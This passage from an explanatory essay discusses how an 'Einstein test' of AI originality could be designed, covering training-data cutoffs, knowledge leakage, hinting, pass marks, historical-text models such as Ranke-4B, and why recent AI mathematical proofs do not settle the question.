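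| The task and setting | Derive a breakthrough such as general relativity | What question the AI receives, and whether another discovery would count |
| The human help allowed | None, since it must work "independently" | Whether the wording of a question counts as help |
| The pass mark and its judge | What Einstein achieved in 1915 | Which equations or predictions are enough, and who decides |
| The number of tries and the deadline | Nothing stated | How many theories the AI may propose |

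The cutoff date determines how much of the work remains. By the end of 1911, Einstein had published the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects, and had predicted that the sun bends starlight. Mathematicians had developed the geometry he would need, and astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit Newton's theory. In 1913, Einstein and Marcel Grossmann published a draft theory that contained much of the final mathematics, so moving the cutoff from 1911 to 1913 would make the test much easier.

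Later knowledge can also leak in. A scanned book from 1905 may have a modern introduction, and a library may have recorded the wrong date for a journal. Developers usually teach a model to answer questions by training it on example conversations, which may contain modern ideas if people or AI models write them today. Evaluators could detect large leaks by asking the model about the First World War or the structure of DNA, but a single paragraph about curved space-time could spoil the result and would be much harder to find.

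The people who write the questions know the answer, so they can also leak it in a subtler way, through hints. Asking whether gravity might be the curvature of space and time reveals the theory. Asking for a theory of gravity that agrees with Einstein's special relativity of 1905 is fairer, since several physicists were working on that problem by 1912. The strictest version would give the model a library and no question, to test whether it could find the problem for itself.

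The organisers should also require the model to submit a single theory and defend it with evidence from its own time. If a model produces 10,000 theories and a modern physicist picks out the correct one, the physicist has done an essential part of the work. A reasonable pass mark would be equations equivalent to Einstein's, together with a correct calculation of the unexplained part of Mercury's motion, about 43 arcseconds per century.

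### Models trained on old text

Nobody appears to have passed the Einstein test or run it under rules this strict, but researchers have built language models from historical text. Ranke-4B, a family of models from researchers in Zurich and Cologne, has versions with different cutoff dates, the earliest in 1913. The researchers built them mainly to study the past, since a model whose training text predates the First World War can answer questions without hindsight. A 1913 cutoff is slightly too late for the Einstein test because the training text could include Einstein and Grossmann's draft.

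The size of the training data is a bigger obstacle. Each Ranke-4B model learned from about 80 billion tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on more than 15 trillion, nearly 190 times as many. Developers can scan more old books and newspapers, but the amount of physics written by 1911 is fixed. They could use a modern model to generate more text in the style of the period, but that might bring back the knowledge they had removed.

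A failure would therefore be hard to interpret, because the model might lack originality or might have been trained on too little text to become good at physics. Researchers could test its grasp of physics with ordinary problems from 1911. If it couldn't solve exercises that students of the time could, its failure to discover general relativity wouldn't show whether a better-trained AI could discover it.

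The test also has no partial score, but the organisers could add one by testing the same 1911 model on several later discoveries. They could ask it about the structure of the atom, where Niels Bohr made his breakthrough in 1913, and about the matching coastlines of Africa and South America, which Alfred Wegener explained by continental drift in 1912. Testing several discoveries in different fields would also reduce the role of luck.

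Originality is different from generality. As with the Nobel-calibre task in the Marcus–Brundage bet, failing a test of original discovery would reveal little about whether a model has ordinary human intelligence. A model that passed would have done something extraordinary but might still be unable to run a shop or follow a film.

### Why mathematical proofs don't settle it

The mathematical proofs of 2026 are strong evidence that AI can produce original work. Nobody had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis before that year, so no model could have copied one from its training data. This makes an open problem a cleaner test of originality than an old discovery, whose answer may be in the training data. A computer can also check the proof, which removes most of the disagreement about whether the work is good.

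But the Einstein test requires an AI to find the question itself. Mathematicians had long agreed that the Riemann hypothesis was important, so the AI didn't have to do that. Hassabis has said that solving an equation or a conjecture isn't enough, and that an AI would have to come up with groundbreaking conjectures of its own, according to heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*. A physical theory also has to be both consistent and true of the world, and a proof checker can't determine physical facts such as whether the sun bends starlight.

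The proofs also came from several systems. OpenAI says the unreleased model that generated its proposed Navier–Stokes proof is more capable than GPT-6 Astra, which the company used afterwards to formalise and verify the result. AGI Society points out that Astra does not necessarily have all the abilities that several systems have shown between them.

Researchers could test whether today's models can form new theories without limiting their training data to old text. A model would propose a theory about an unsolved question in physics or biology, and researchers would publish its predictions before anyone ran the experiments. The results couldn't leak into the training data because they wouldn't exist yet, and developers could use their best models. However, the experimental results could take years to arrive. Astronomers first confirmed Einstein's prediction of how much the sun bends starlight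 in 1919, four years after he completed general relativity.
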